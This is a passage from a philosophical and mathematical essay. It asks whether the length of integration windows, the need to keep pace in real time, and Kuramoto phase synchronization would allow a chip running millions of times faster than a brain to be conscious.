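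In one of their examples, eight noisy units form two groups of four that roughly copy each other. No set of individual units has a φ above 0.135. When each group counts as a single unit, whose state depends on one of its members over two updates, φ rises to 1.118. Coarser units can have a higher φ because grouping removes some of the noise in how one state leads to the next. But a single noisy unit becomes harder to predict with every update, so grouping its updates only lowers φ. In an example from *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), the coarser description has the higher φ only when p, which controls how random the units are, is between 0.096 and 0.5.

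*Consciousness and complexity* describes a similar trade-off in measurements of brains. Over seconds, activity averages out into a few distinguishable states. Over a few milliseconds, recordings of single neurons miss much of their influence on one another, because synapses sometimes fail and signals take time to cross the brain. One might therefore expect φ to peak between these timescales.

Suppose that a patch of brain tissue updates once a millisecond, and that a chip has the same transition probabilities but updates 25 million times faster. This table uses made-up φ values to show how the rule works.

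| Grain in updates | Length in tissue | Length in chip | φ (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 0.04 ns | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 ms | 0.4 ns | 0.6 |
| 30 | 30 ms | 1.2 ns | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 ms | 4 ns | 0.8 |
| 300 | 300 ms | 12 ns | 0.2 |

The rule selects 30 updates in both cases, which is 30 milliseconds for the tissue and 1.2 nanoseconds for the chip. The length of an update makes no difference to the calculation, which uses only the transition probabilities from one update to the next. If physics has a smallest time step that brains and chips share, the chip's moment would cover fewer of those steps, but the rule sets no minimum number. Whether a real chip has a high φ at any grain depends on its wiring, not its speed.

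IIT's supporters give figures in milliseconds for people. Marshall and colleagues suggest about 30 milliseconds, assuming that the units are minicolumns (narrow columns of cortical neurons). Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, put the theory's current prediction at 100 to 300 milliseconds. Calculating the figure would require the brain's full transition probabilities, which nobody has. Marshall and colleagues instead compare their estimate with the interval below which people perceive successive stimuli as simultaneous.

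Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, looked for the grain at which φ is greatest in fruit flies. They simulated two units that influence each other after a delay of 10 steps, and φ was greatest at a grain of 10 steps. They also analysed electrical recordings from the brains of 13 flies, two recording sites at a time, and φ did not peak at any intermediate grain, whether the flies were awake or anaesthetised. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised φ did peak at about 5 milliseconds when they compared states separated by a given delay, but not when they averaged the signal over time bins. The simulation supports the idea that the grain at which φ peaks depends on a system's own delays, but the fly recordings are much weaker evidence that a waking brain has the single best grain that IIT requires.

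*System, Subsystem, Hive* raises two more conditions on the theory: two very different grains must not tie for the greatest φ, and the grain with the greatest φ should stay the same at least within one state of consciousness.

The rule has an awkward consequence for synchrony theories. As Marshall and colleagues point out, a change in the timing of spikes does not affect experience unless it switches the state of a unit at the chosen grain. With a grain of 30 milliseconds, two gamma rhythms could drift out of step without any change in experience, provided every unit stayed on or off as before. (IIT's supporters had separately predicted sustained synchrony in posterior cortex during a percept, and a large experiment did not find it.)

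The grain also does not determine how long the present feels. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) describes the felt present as a structure of moments in which longer moments include shorter ones. A review, *Integrated information theory* (2026), links the feeling of flow to neurons connected in a one-way chain. On this account, a state that lasts 30 milliseconds could support an experience in which a whole tune seems to unfold. If IIT is right, the same structure built from nanosecond parts would support the same experience.

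### Whether a moment can be spread across its window

Choosing a window settles which events count towards a moment, but it leaves open whether those events must ever be present together. Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, makes this question precise. He treats time as a count of steps, with a new step whenever the state of the world changes, and a window as a run of Δ + 1 consecutive steps. A moment of experience has several ingredients, and each ingredient is true or false at every step. A window can then contain them in two ways:

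- The ingredients occur separately if, for each one, there is some step at which it is true.
- The ingredients occur together if there is some step at which all of them are true.

A device could have three states, with only "red" true in state a, only "round" true in state b, and both true in state c. In a window consisting of a followed by b, red and round both occur, but the device is never in a red-and-round state. Bennett's central theorem is the general version of this, that ingredients which occur together must each occur, but can each occur without ever occurring together. A further theorem is that if some content needs n contributors active at once, and the hardware can never activate n in the same step, then no window contains them all together, however long it is.

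The theorems are sound, but they are not about experience. To apply them to consciousness, Bennett adds an assumption he calls Chord, that a moment is experienced only if all its ingredients are true together at some step in its window. The rival assumption, Arpeggio, is that each ingredient has to occur somewhere in the window, and that at least some moments whose ingredients never coincide are experienced. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) stresses that Arpeggio contradicts Chord and is not just a weaker version of it. Under Chord, software on a strictly sequential processor could not have any experience that needs two simultaneous contributors, even if it behaved exactly like a system that did have one.

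Bennett supports Chord with evidence from neuroscience. In one experiment he cites, only stimuli that people consciously saw produced long-range gamma synchrony, although local activity was similar for seen and unseen stimuli. In another, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse stayed local during non-REM sleep instead of spreading. He grants that such findings do not prove Chord and adopts it as a working hypothesis.

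The findings don't clearly favour Chord over Arpeggio, though. Phase locking allows a steady lag between regions, and even synchrony with no average lag leaves spikes scattered over several milliseconds. Chord requires everything to hold at a single step, the smallest change there is. Activity that was well coordinated over 20 milliseconds but never complete at any one step could produce the same recordings.

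It is also unclear what the ingredients are. A neuron has a voltage at an instant, but it has a firing rate or a frequency only over a period of time, and the same is true of phase-locking between two neurons. If experience depends on properties like these, its ingredients already extend over many steps. Bennett's own formalism also lets us treat a whole window as a single state, and ingredients that occurred at different times in the window are then all true of that state. A defender of Chord therefore needs to argue that the finest level of description is the one that counts.

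Memory raises another difficulty, because a sequential processor can work out "red", store the result, and still hold it when it works out "round", so that both are true at the same step. Bennett's hardware theorem excludes this case by counting only active contributors, so his conclusion about sequential processors assumes that a stored value does not contribute to experience. He also acknowledges that real machines are not perfectly sequential at the physical level, and that someone would have to establish which physical scale matters.

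Bennett's argument gives no reason to disqualify hardware for being fast. The window's length, Δ, is counted in steps, which could each take a millisecond or a nanosecond, so its duration depends on how quickly the system changes. An array of coupled oscillators also has many contributors active at once, whatever its speed.

### Several windows at once

A listener can follow a speech sound and the sentence it belongs to at the same time, which suggests that one integration window may not be enough. In *Hierarchical consciousness*, Riddle and Schooler (2024) propose the Nested Observer Windows model, in which the brain has many windows of different sizes. An observer window is a system that integrates information within limits of space and time. Its parts oscillate with no phase lag between them. Windows of similar size communicate by keeping a constant phase lag, and cross-frequency coupling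 connects small, fast windows to the larger, slower ones that contain them.

In Riddle and Schooler's model, neurons integrate signals over milliseconds and regions of cortex operate at 1 to 50 Hz. Unified experience belongs to the largest window, the apex, which they place between 0.1 and 1 Hz. Their best guess is 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every 5 seconds. The apex could combine eight speech sounds, 125 milliseconds apart, into a one-second sentence, or five glances, 200 milliseconds apart, into a view of a landscape.

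A five-second window seems far too slow, since people can notice a click. Riddle and Schooler reply that faster windows supply the click, and that people mistake the speed of what they observe for the speed of the observer. Their reply is consistent, but it makes the slow apex hard to test for, because no report of a fast event could count against it. They admit that the evidence for it is limited. Slow activity also increases in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, when experience fades. They discuss the neuroscientist Georg Northoff's proposal that slow activity supports consciousness only while coupled to faster activity, which might explain this.

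In Riddle and Schooler's model, each window combines information within a cycle of its own rhythm, so the window's length depends on its frequency. They accept, for example, that vision works in cycles near 10 Hz, which would tie perceptual timing to alpha frequency. If the apex runs 200 times slower than a 40 Hz rhythm, a gigahertz system with the same structure would have an apex at 5 megahertz and a cycle of 200 nanoseconds. An array with only one frequency would lack the nested levels whether it ran at 40 Hz or at a gigahertz. Riddle and Schooler also suggest that proteins, which change shape within microseconds, are observer windows. On a panpsychist version of the model, which they consider but do not insist on, those windows would be conscious. However, they think the required synchrony probably needs biological infrastructure, which might rule out a chip for reasons other than speed.

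Winters's *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape* (2021) also places fast processes inside slower ones, but defines them by causation instead of rhythm. Its central quantity, integrated causality, is the causal influence that a set of neurons have on one another, divided by the time that influence takes. On this theory, a large system of cortex and thalamus in a conscious brain has some integrated causality, and smaller subsystems within it have more. The large system is the point of view, and the subsystems are the contents that it experiences. This would explain why some epileptic seizures abolish consciousness while synchronizing the whole brain, since no subsystem then has more integrated causality than the rest.

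If C is the causal influence and T is the time it takes, a subsystem becomes content when its C/T is higher than the whole system's. Speeding up every process by the same factor raises both ratios by that factor, so the same subsystems become content. Even if there were an absolute threshold for C/T, a faster system would reach it more easily. Winters allows that other kinds of system with the same nested structure could be conscious. He also thinks it is too early to commit to a physical formula, and until there is a way to calculate C, the theory cannot make exact predictions about any particular device.

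### Seconds, cycles and dynamics

The table below applies a speed-up of 25 million to a human figure for each account, taken from the account itself where it has one. For Varela, the figure is half a second, which falls within his middle scale.

| Account | What determines the window's length | Unit | Human figure | After speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varela | Time for an assembly to form and dissolve | System's own dynamics | 500 ms | 20 ns |
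| IIT | Grain with the greatest φ | System's own dynamics | 30 ms | 1.2 ns |
| Bennett | A number of steps of change | System's own dynamics | None | – |
| Nested Observer Windows | Cycle of each window's rhythm | Cycles | 5 s at the apex | 200 ns |
| Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape | Time that causal influence takes | System's own dynamics | None | – |

In every row, the window shrinks along with the processes inside it, so the same events still fall into the same moment. A window fixed in seconds would stay the same length however fast those processes ran. Suppose consciousness required a system to integrate information over at least 100 milliseconds. A copy of a brain that ran 25 million times faster would complete the same integration in 4 nanoseconds, and would fail the requirement only because of its speed.

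This requirement concerns how long integration lasts, which an oscillator's frequency does not determine. A gigahertz chip could meet it if a slow component combined each input with whatever arrived over the next 100 milliseconds, even though the chip's oscillators would complete 100 million cycles in that time. Requiring a window of a fixed number of seconds therefore excludes a sped-up brain, but not every system with fast parts.

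Any particular length seems hard to justify. Proposed lengths for humans range from 30 milliseconds to 5 seconds, partly because theorists mean different things by a moment. Jura (2020), in *Synaptic clock as a neural substrate of consciousness*, cites measurements of flicker fusion, the point at which a flashing light starts to look steady, which imply that visual stimuli persist for less than 10 milliseconds in some insects and nearly 100 in turtles. Flicker fusion measures vision, and an animal might pass such a test without being conscious. But if both animals are conscious, the measurements are a reason to doubt that all conscious moments have the same length. Jura proposes that the length of a moment depends on how long changes at synapses persist, and therefore differs between species, brain regions and kinds of information.

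A better reason to require a window of seconds is the pace of events outside the system. Speech sounds may arrive every 125 milliseconds regardless of what is listening, and more than 600,000 windows of 200 nanoseconds would pass between one sound and the next. A chip with such a short window could not hear a word as it was spoken unless some slower process held the sounds until they could be combined.

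## The view that a conscious system must keep pace with its body and surroundings

A ball thrown across a garden is in the air for perhaps 600 milliseconds, and the person catching it needs roughly 200 to see where it is going and start to move. Whether the catch is possible depends on the ratio

R = T/t

where T is how long an outside event lasts and t is how long the system takes to register the event and respond. The catcher's R is 3. If R falls below 1, the ball lands before the hand moves. Speeding up the catcher alone by a factor of 25 million raises R to 75 million, but speeding up the catcher and the ball together leaves it at 3.

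The real-time view holds that a conscious system needs an R within some suitable range. Clearly, anything that has to act needs a minimum R. Gigahertz chips have a high R, so the view counts against them only if R can also be too high, and only if an R outside the range affects experience as well as competence.

### Dennett's argument from speed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, defended a minimum speed requirement. He was responding to John Searle, who had argued that running the right program could never be enough for a mind, because a man could follow rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any Chinese. Dennett agreed that the brain's causal powers matter, but he thought the important ones were powers of control, which depend on speed.

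One of Dennett's examples is a brain in a two-dimensional world. Its wires could not pass over one another, so signals would have to take turns at junctions. However richly connected it was, such a brain would be slow, and a creature that can't keep up with the relevant changes around it is not intelligent in practice. Dennett added that only relative speed matters. If the relevant events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor without becoming any less intelligent.

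Dennett also imagined two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. Dennett thought we may therefore call the fast one "literally a mind", but not the slow one. Slowing down the outside world would do just as well as speeding up the machine, he wrote, "if that made sense". He did not think that speed above some critical level produces a mysterious extra effect.

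Dennett's practical worry was that electronics would be too slow. He cited Terrence Sejnowski's estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the day could perform. Supercomputers have since passed that speed. His principle doesn't depend on the estimate. It sets only a minimum speed, because a computer must be fast enough to work with a body's sensors and muscles or motors, but one that is faster than necessary can wait.

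The argument also does not cover consciousness, which Dennett expressly left for another occasion. One of his examples shows why a further argument is needed to extend it to consciousness. He asked whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or just have brains that are "terribly slowed down", and remarked that the condition is crippling either way. Such a patient may be unable to cope with a busy street, but nobody would conclude from this that he experiences nothing.

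An argument about control applies to experience only if experience partly consists in dealing with the world. In 2001, Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë proposed that seeing consists in using practical knowledge of how sensory input changes as one moves. A system running 25 million times too fast would go through millions of its own cycles before a turn of its camera changed the picture, so it might have trouble using such knowledge. If their theory is right, R matters to seeing itself. Otherwise, Dennett's argument shows only that a system with a low R is helpless, and a helpless system could still be fully conscious.

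### Deadlines

In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein argue that for many computers, correct timing is part of the task. Philosophers, by contrast, often identify a computation with its sequence of steps and treat its speed as a fact about the hardware. Ritchie and Klein borrow the engineering distinction between hard, firm and soft deadlines. Missing a *hard* deadline is a total failure. A system can occasionally miss a *firm* deadline, but a late result is worthless. After a *soft* deadline, the result gradually loses its value.

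Their main example is the version of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a home games console. The television drew one line of the picture every 63.6 microseconds, whether or not the program was ready. The console had no dedicated video memory, and its graphics chip was designed for backgrounds whose right half mirrored the left. Pac-Man eats the wafers in his maze unevenly, so the two halves soon differ. The program therefore had to set the graphics for the left half before each line began, then change them just before the beam reached the right half. The programmers could not do this fast enough to draw round wafers, so the Atari's wafers are rectangles, a shape nobody could explain from the rules of Pac-Man alone.

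R can also be too high in this case. A processor a thousand times faster, running the same instructions from the start of each line, would switch to the right half's graphics while the beam was still drawing the left. A programmer can easily fix this by adding instructions that make the processor wait. Ritchie and Klein stress that real-time computing needs accurate and predictable timing, which is different from speed. They also hold that different kinds of hardware can perform a real-time task, provided each can meet the deadlines set by whatever it connects to.

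Ritchie and Klein suggest that the brain may be a real-time computer, but they make no claim about consciousness. Their distinction between hard, firm and soft deadlines helps show what such a claim would involve. If consciousness had hard deadlines, one late response would end it, but people who react late to a red light do not black out. Firm deadlines are more plausible for particular contents of consciousness. For example, a sound that reaches the relevant process too late might drop out of the experience of a word. Soft deadlines would make experience poorer as timing got worse. With either firm or soft deadlines, a badly timed system might have fragmentary experience instead of none.

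Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, examine what this view would imply for computers. They classify 14 objections to digital consciousness by level and by degree of force. An objection can concern a system's inputs and outputs (level 1), its algorithms (level 2) or its physical make-up (level 3). A degree 1 objection counts against computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness, but doesn't rule out conscious digital machines. A degree 2 objection implies that such machines would be difficult to build, and a degree 3 objection implies that they would be impossible.

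They put the claim that physical time matters at level 2, degree 1. The claim conflicts with some definitions of computational functionalism, which include a computation's steps but not how long each one takes. It is still compatible with the general idea of computational functionalism, because the definition of the computation can include timing. A digital machine with the right timing could then still be conscious.

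Campero and colleagues also list a related but much stronger objection, which they put at level 1, degree 3. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness depends on chaotic coupling between brain, body and environment, which digital computers can only approximate. A claim about pace is therefore not enough for the real-time view to exclude all digital machines. That would require a claim like Landgrebe and Smith's about the kind of coupling involved.

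### Physical time in a living body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, gives a different reason for thinking that time matters. He points out that only the order of the steps counts in a Turing-style computation, so a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the computation. A living body, however, must constantly work to keep itself from decaying, so its activity is tied to continuous physical time. Seth adds that experience flows instead of jumping from one state to the next.

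This argument concerns the pace of the body's own upkeep. A cell has to repair itself at least as fast as it breaks down. This too is a ratio, and the rates of repair and breakdown can change together. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos for years, and many develop normally afterwards because the cold halts both processes. Seth gives no speed at which a conscious system must run. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he lists "fine-grained timing relations" among the things that Turing computation leaves out, but again gives no number.

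Part of the contrast is also less sharp for real machines than for abstract algorithms. *Computation & Consciousness* points out that every running computation unfolds as the physical dynamics of some hardware. Seth grants that computers, unlike computations, exist in time and spend energy keeping their ones and zeros from decaying. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner objects more generally that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

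Oscillator chips are hard to place in Seth's contrast. Their phases change continuously, they compute through the timing of those changes, and each oscillator soon stops unless power replaces the energy it loses. In these respects, a gigahertz array depends on physical time as much as a neuron does. However, it does not rebuild its own parts, and Seth thinks this kind of self-production probably matters. If he is right, the chip lacks something important whether it runs at gigahertz frequencies or at 40 Hz.

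### A tenth of a second at one gigahertz

A ball that crosses a camera's view in 100 milliseconds does so over 4 cycles of a 40 Hz rhythm, or 100 million cycles of a 1 GHz rhythm. If the fast system also combined input over 4 cycles, its window would last 4 nanoseconds. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 80 nanometres in that time, much less than a wavelength of visible light, so nothing would appear to move within a window. A camera taking 1,000 pictures a second would deliver a new one only every million cycles of the fast rhythm.

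A buffer could fix part of this by storing 100 milliseconds of pictures and then playing them to the chip in 4 nanoseconds. The start and end of the ball's flight would then fall within one window, so the chip could detect the motion. If the buffer did this ten times a second and the chip chose a movement after each burst, the chip could react about as promptly as a person.

But the pictures in each burst are a recording, so nothing the chip does during a burst can change what it receives until the next one. Between bursts, it would have to sit idle or do something else for more than 99.9999 per cent of the time. A buffer therefore restores competent perception and action, but makes the exchange intermittent rather than continuous. Whether that is enough depends on why exchange was supposed to matter. It would be enough for Dennett's purposes, since the chip could guide a body.

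Another solution is to build a slow process out of the fast ones. A counter could complete one cycle for every 25 million cycles of the oscillators, which would give a 40 Hz rhythm. Two uncoupled oscillators whose frequencies differ by 40 Hz also drift through a full cycle of relative phase 40 times a second. A process at this pace could follow the ball and adjust the camera as the ball moved, restoring the exchange that a buffer loses.

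The slow process would leave the gigahertz synchrony as fast as before. For a synchrony theorist, the chip now keeps pace with the world if the conscious process is the slow one, but not if experience depends on phase relations among the gigahertz oscillators themselves. In that case, the slow process only links the oscillators to the world, much as the buffer did.

Brains also have fast parts, since the molecules inside a neuron change state far more quickly than the neuron fires. Dennett wondered whether neurons might use that speed to process information. Llinás told him in conversation that they could not, because the molecules' effects would have to spread and grow before influencing a spike, which would take up all the time gained. Nobody thinks that fast molecules make a brain too fast to be conscious. So the real-time view should apply to the level at which a system perceives and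 acts, and a chip's clock speed does not determine what happens at that level.

### Dreaming and paralysis

In 1947, an anaesthetist named Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a curare drug while they kept him breathing artificially. He remained awake and afterwards described what they had said and done. Patients with locked-in syndrome may be able to move only their eyes, but they are still conscious. Experience therefore doesn't require a person to act on the world at the time. But Smith could still hear, so at least his perception was keeping pace with his surroundings.

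Dreaming is a harder case for the real-time view because it removes most perception as well. In REM sleep, where Llinás found strong 40 Hz activity, the brain blocks most movement and responds only weakly to sounds and lights, yet people dream vividly. Someone who dreams of running for a train has no real train to keep pace with. If consciousness required a suitable R at every moment, dreams would be impossible.

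The dreamer's brain still helps to regulate heartbeat and breathing, so dreaming is no objection to Seth's argument about upkeep. Someone who thinks a conscious system must keep pace with outside events can reply to the objection in two main ways.

The first reply is that the coupling may be historical. A dreaming brain draws on habits and expectations it acquired while awake, in a world with a certain pace. Lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming, have marked the start and end of counting with agreed eye movements, and counting takes them about as long as it does when they are awake. That fits the historical reply, although it would also happen if the tempo came from the properties of neurons. But a brain that grew up at the ordinary pace and then became 25 million times faster would have the same history as before. The reply therefore accommodates dreaming by dropping the requirement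 that a conscious system keep pace with its surroundings now, which was the reason to doubt that fast chips could be conscious.

Alternatively, the system may only need to be able to keep pace, whether or not it is doing so. A dreamer meets this requirement because they could wake up and catch a ball. This keeps the limit on speed, but it makes present experience depend on something the brain is not currently doing. Campero and colleagues discuss a similar worry about computation, which depends on what a system would have done with other inputs, whereas consciousness presumably depends only on what actually happens. It is also unclear which capacities count. Someone with locked-in syndrome could catch a ball if a surgeon repaired the brainstem, and a fast chip could catch one if an engineer added a buffer.

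Seth mentions cerebral organoids, small brain-like structures grown from human stem cells, as a possible test case. A typical organoid has no body or surroundings to deal with, so it has neither the history nor the capacity that the two versions of the view require. A conscious organoid of this kind would refute both versions, but there is no accepted way to find out whether an organoid is conscious.

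### An equally fast world

Dennett wasn't sure that slowing down the outside world made sense, but we can speed up a simulated world. Suppose a gigahertz system runs in a simulated garden where everything happens 25 million times faster than in a real one. A ball that would take 600 milliseconds to cross a real garden crosses this one in 24 nanoseconds. Every R returns to its ordinary value because the deadlines have shortened by the same factor as the system's own timescale.

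This garden would be hard to build. If a convincing one needs 1,000 updates for each second of its own time, it would need 25 billion updates in each second of ours, and an ordinary processor completes only a few billion clock cycles in that time. This is an engineering problem, though, and a simple garden on specialised hardware might avoid it.

If the real-time view requires only that a system keep pace with its body and surroundings, this system satisfies it. A simulated garden doesn't rule out consciousness, since people wearing virtual-reality headsets are conscious of simulated gardens. Seth's warning that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet doesn't settle the matter, because only the surroundings are simulated here and the oscillators are physical. He accepts that if computation is enough for consciousness, virtual bodies and worlds should be enough too. If life is also necessary,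 the system is not conscious at any speed, because it has no living body.

Two identical gigahertz chips could receive the same signals, one by interacting with the simulated garden and the other from an exact recording of what the garden sent to the first. If both chips start in the same state and noise affects them identically, their oscillators go through the same phases at the same times. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires live exchange must say that only the first chip could be conscious, even though the same things happen inside both.

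## The view that only the pattern of phase relations matters

Anyone who thinks consciousness depends only on phase relations should treat those two chips alike, because their oscillators go through the same phases in the same order. They should also treat a fast chip and a slow one alike if both go through the same sequence, because speed makes no essential difference on this relational view.

Like the 40 Hz theories, the relational view ties consciousness to synchrony, but it doesn't require a particular frequency. Godfrey-Smith (2026) describes the link between gamma oscillations and consciousness as still very controversial, but adds that the general principle behind it has broader uses. The relational view applies that principle about as broadly as possible. Its best support is mathematical, since the equations that describe synchronization apply equally at any speed.

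### The Kuramoto model

The equation for two clocks extends to any number of oscillators. In the full Kuramoto model, the phase of oscillator i changes at the rate

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + (K/N) Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i)

Here θ_i is the phase of oscillator i and t is time. The oscillator's natural frequency, ω_i, is the rate at which its phase would advance if it were alone, in radians per second. (A full cycle is 2π radians, so 40 Hz is about 251 radians per second.) N is the number of oscillators and K is the coupling strength. Σ_j adds up the effects of all the oscillators j, from 1 to N. An oscillator slightly ahead of i speeds it up, and one slightly behind slows it down. Because this version divides by N, a pair locks if its detuning is no larger than K, rather than 2K.

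One way to measure overall synchrony is to draw each phase as an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, then average the arrows. The average arrow has length r and direction ψ. The value of r is 1 when all the phases are equal and 0 when the arrows cancel out. Two pendulums that always swing in opposite directions have an r of 0, even though their phases are locked. Because r measures only how similar the phases are, a relational theorist needs the full set of phase differences.

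With r and ψ, the equation becomes

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + K r sin(ψ − θ_i)

so each oscillator in effect responds only to the average. Gupta, Campa and Ruffo (2014), in *Kuramoto model of synchronization*, explain how this divides the population. Oscillators whose natural frequencies are within Kr of the mean lock to the average, each at its own fixed phase difference, while the rest keep drifting. Synchrony therefore sustains itself, because a larger r lets more oscillators lock, which keeps r large. In a very large network, this works only if K exceeds a critical value,

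K_c = 2/(π g(0))

where g(0) is the density of natural frequencies at their mean. The more closely the frequencies cluster, the higher g(0) is and the less coupling they need.

### The same pattern at another speed

Suppose that we know the phases θ_i(t) in one network. Now build a second network with the same starting phases, but multiply every natural frequency and the coupling by λ. A reasonable guess is that the second network repeats the history of the first, λ times faster:

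φ_i(t) = θ_i(λt)

To check the guess, we work out how fast φ_i changes. It changes λ times as fast as θ_i did at the corresponding moment, so

dφ_i/dt = λω_i + (λK/N) Σ_j sin(φ_j − φ_i)

This is the equation of the second network, so the guess is right. Any phase difference that appears in the first network after one second appears in the second after 1/λ seconds. The same oscillators lock in the same order, with the same leads and lags.

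The proof works for any system whose rates of change depend only on its current state, whether or not they involve a sine. This includes far more detailed models of neurons. We have to multiply every rate by the same factor, and if outside signals affect the system, they have to speed up too, as they did in the fast garden.

Suppose, for example, that the natural frequencies follow a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with long tails. Its half-width γ is the distance from the center at which the curve falls to half its peak height. The peak height is 1/(πγ), so the formula for the critical coupling gives K_c = 2γ.

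In a 40 Hz network with a half-width of 2 Hz, γ is 12.6 radians per second and the critical coupling is about 25 per second. In a 1 GHz network with the same relative spread, the half-width is 50 MHz and the critical coupling is about 6.3 × 10⁸ per second. Above the critical value, r depends only on the ratio of the two couplings. *A linear reformulation of the Kuramoto model of self-synchronizing oscillators* (2007) gives a formula equivalent to

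r = √(1 − K_c/K)

When K is twice its critical value, r is 0.71 and about 78 per cent of the oscillators lock in both networks. An oscillator with a natural frequency of 42 Hz runs 21 degrees ahead of the average phase in the slow network, as does its 1.05 GHz counterpart in the fast one.

Synchrony also takes the same number of cycles to develop in both networks. According to the analysis in *Correlations, fluctuations and stability of a finite-size network of coupled oscillators* (2007), synchrony initially grows out of disorder at a rate of K/2 − γ. The time constant is therefore 80 milliseconds for the slow network and 3.2 nanoseconds for the fast one, or 3.2 cycles in each case.

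### Noise and delay

Real oscillators are noisy. *Phase synchronization on scale-free and random networks in the presence of noise* (2008) reports that random disturbances of strength D on each oscillator raise the critical coupling for a Lorentzian spread to 2(γ + D). If D is 5 per second, the critical coupling in our example rises from 25 to 35 per second, and the phase of an uncoupled 40 Hz oscillator typically wanders by about 29 degrees per cycle. For a gigahertz oscillator to wander as much per cycle, D must be 1.25 × 10⁸ per second.

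An engineer who swaps slow parts for fast ones won't get this increase automatically, because noise in a chip has its own causes. If D rises by less than the other rates, the fast network will be steadier than the slow one and won't reproduce its behaviour. Even if D does scale, the two networks will match only statistically, producing each pattern with the same probability but not the same sequence of patterns.

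Researchers already use this kind of matching to compare different systems. *Synchronization in cilia carpets and the Kuramoto model with local coupling* (2021) models a carpet of cilia, tiny hairs that beat in coordinated waves. In this model, a noise strength of about 0.18 per second cut the synchronized fraction to one half. In a grid of Kuramoto oscillators, the same reduction required a noise strength equal to a quarter of the coupling strength, K. The researchers therefore set K to 0.72 per second so that both systems would lose synchrony at the same level of noise.

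Delays matter too. *Low Dimensional Behavior of Large Systems of Globally Coupled Oscillators* (2008) mentions two sources: signals take time to travel, for example along axons, and a unit may take time to respond to them. Yeung and Strogatz, in *Time Delay in the Kuramoto Model of Coupled Oscillators*, replaced each oscillator's current phase in the coupling term with its phase a time τ earlier. For a Lorentzian spread around a mean frequency ω₀, they found

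K_c = 2(γ + D)/cos(Ωτ), where Ω = ω₀ − (γ + D) tan(Ωτ)

and Ω is the frequency of the shared rhythm as synchrony begins.

A delay of 5 milliseconds is a fifth of a cycle at 40 Hz. In the noiseless version of our example, it raises the critical coupling from 25 to about 58 per second and lowers the shared rhythm from 40 to about 36 Hz. At 1 GHz, a delay of a fifth of a cycle is 0.2 nanoseconds. Wu and Dhamala (2024) derive similar relations in *Effects of time-delay couplings in the collective frequency of network oscillations* for networks in which some connections pull phases together and others push them apart.

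The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to the cycle. Yeung and Strogatz illustrate this with crickets, which synchronize their chirps by listening to one another. Sound takes about 10 milliseconds to travel between crickets 3 metres apart. They chirp every 300 to 500 milliseconds, so the delay is only 2 or 3 per cent of a cycle and probably has no noticeable effect. At 40 Hz, the same delay would be 40 per cent of a cycle.

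A gigahertz network that kept the 40 Hz original's 5-millisecond delay would behave very differently from it. Its signals would travel through about 750 kilometres of wire and arrive five million cycles late. For identical oscillators with a coupling strength of 1.26 × 10⁹ per second, Yeung and Strogatz's conditions allow about two million stable rhythms at that delay, each with a slightly different frequency, but only one if the delay is scaled to 0.2 nanoseconds.

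### Which ratios have to stay the same

We could also turn a 40 Hz network into a gigahertz one by adding the same amount, just under 1 GHz, to each natural frequency instead of multiplying the frequencies, and leaving the coupling unchanged. If there are no delays, only phase differences enter the equation, so the extra rotation cancels out and the phase relations develop exactly as fast as before. Synchrony still takes about 80 milliseconds to build up, which is now about 80 million cycles.

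This chip would be very hard to make, since its oscillators' natural frequencies would have a half-width of only two parts in a billion. It has the same pattern as the 40 Hz network if the relational view defines a pattern as just a sequence of phase differences. But the chip fits millions of times more cycles into each change, so if the number of cycles per change is also part of the pattern, only the multiplied version has the same pattern as the network.

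Delays are one reason the number of cycles matters. A 5-millisecond delay shifts the phase of a 40 Hz signal by 72 degrees, but shifts a gigahertz signal by millions of full cycles. Adding the same amount to every frequency therefore changes the network's behaviour unless we also adjust the phase at which each signal acts. Cross-frequency coupling is another reason. If a 5 Hz rhythm governs a 40 Hz one, each slow cycle contains eight fast ones, and adding a constant to both frequencies changes that number.

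A relational theorist who accepts these reasons holds that the ratios between frequencies matter, but not their absolute values in hertz. The table below adds noise, delay and a slower rhythm to the example.

| Quantity | 40 Hz network | 1 GHz network | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width of natural frequencies | 2 Hz | 50 MHz | 5% of the mean frequency |
| Noise strength | 5 per second | 1.25 × 10⁸ per second | About 29° of wander per cycle |
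| Delay | 5 ms | 0.2 ns | A fifth of a cycle |
| Critical coupling without noise or delay | 25 per second | 6.3 × 10⁸ per second | Twice the half-width in radians per second |
| Critical coupling with both | 76 per second | 1.9 × 10⁹ per second | Six times the half-width in radians per second |
| Slower rhythm | 5 Hz | 125 MHz | Eight fast cycles per slow cycle |

Oscillation frequencies vary within a single brain. Lowet, De Weerd and colleagues (2022) report in *Tuning Neural Synchronization* that raising the contrast of an image can raise the gamma frequency in the primary visual cortex by about 20 Hz in monkeys and 10 Hz in people. Gamma in this area is also a few hertz faster than in V4, a later visual area. They argue that whether two areas lock depends on the balance between the difference in their frequencies, called detuning, and the strength of their coupling. They describe a mouse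 hippocampus kept alive outside the body, in which two distant regions shared a theta rhythm. After researchers cut the tissue between them, each region oscillated at its own frequency.

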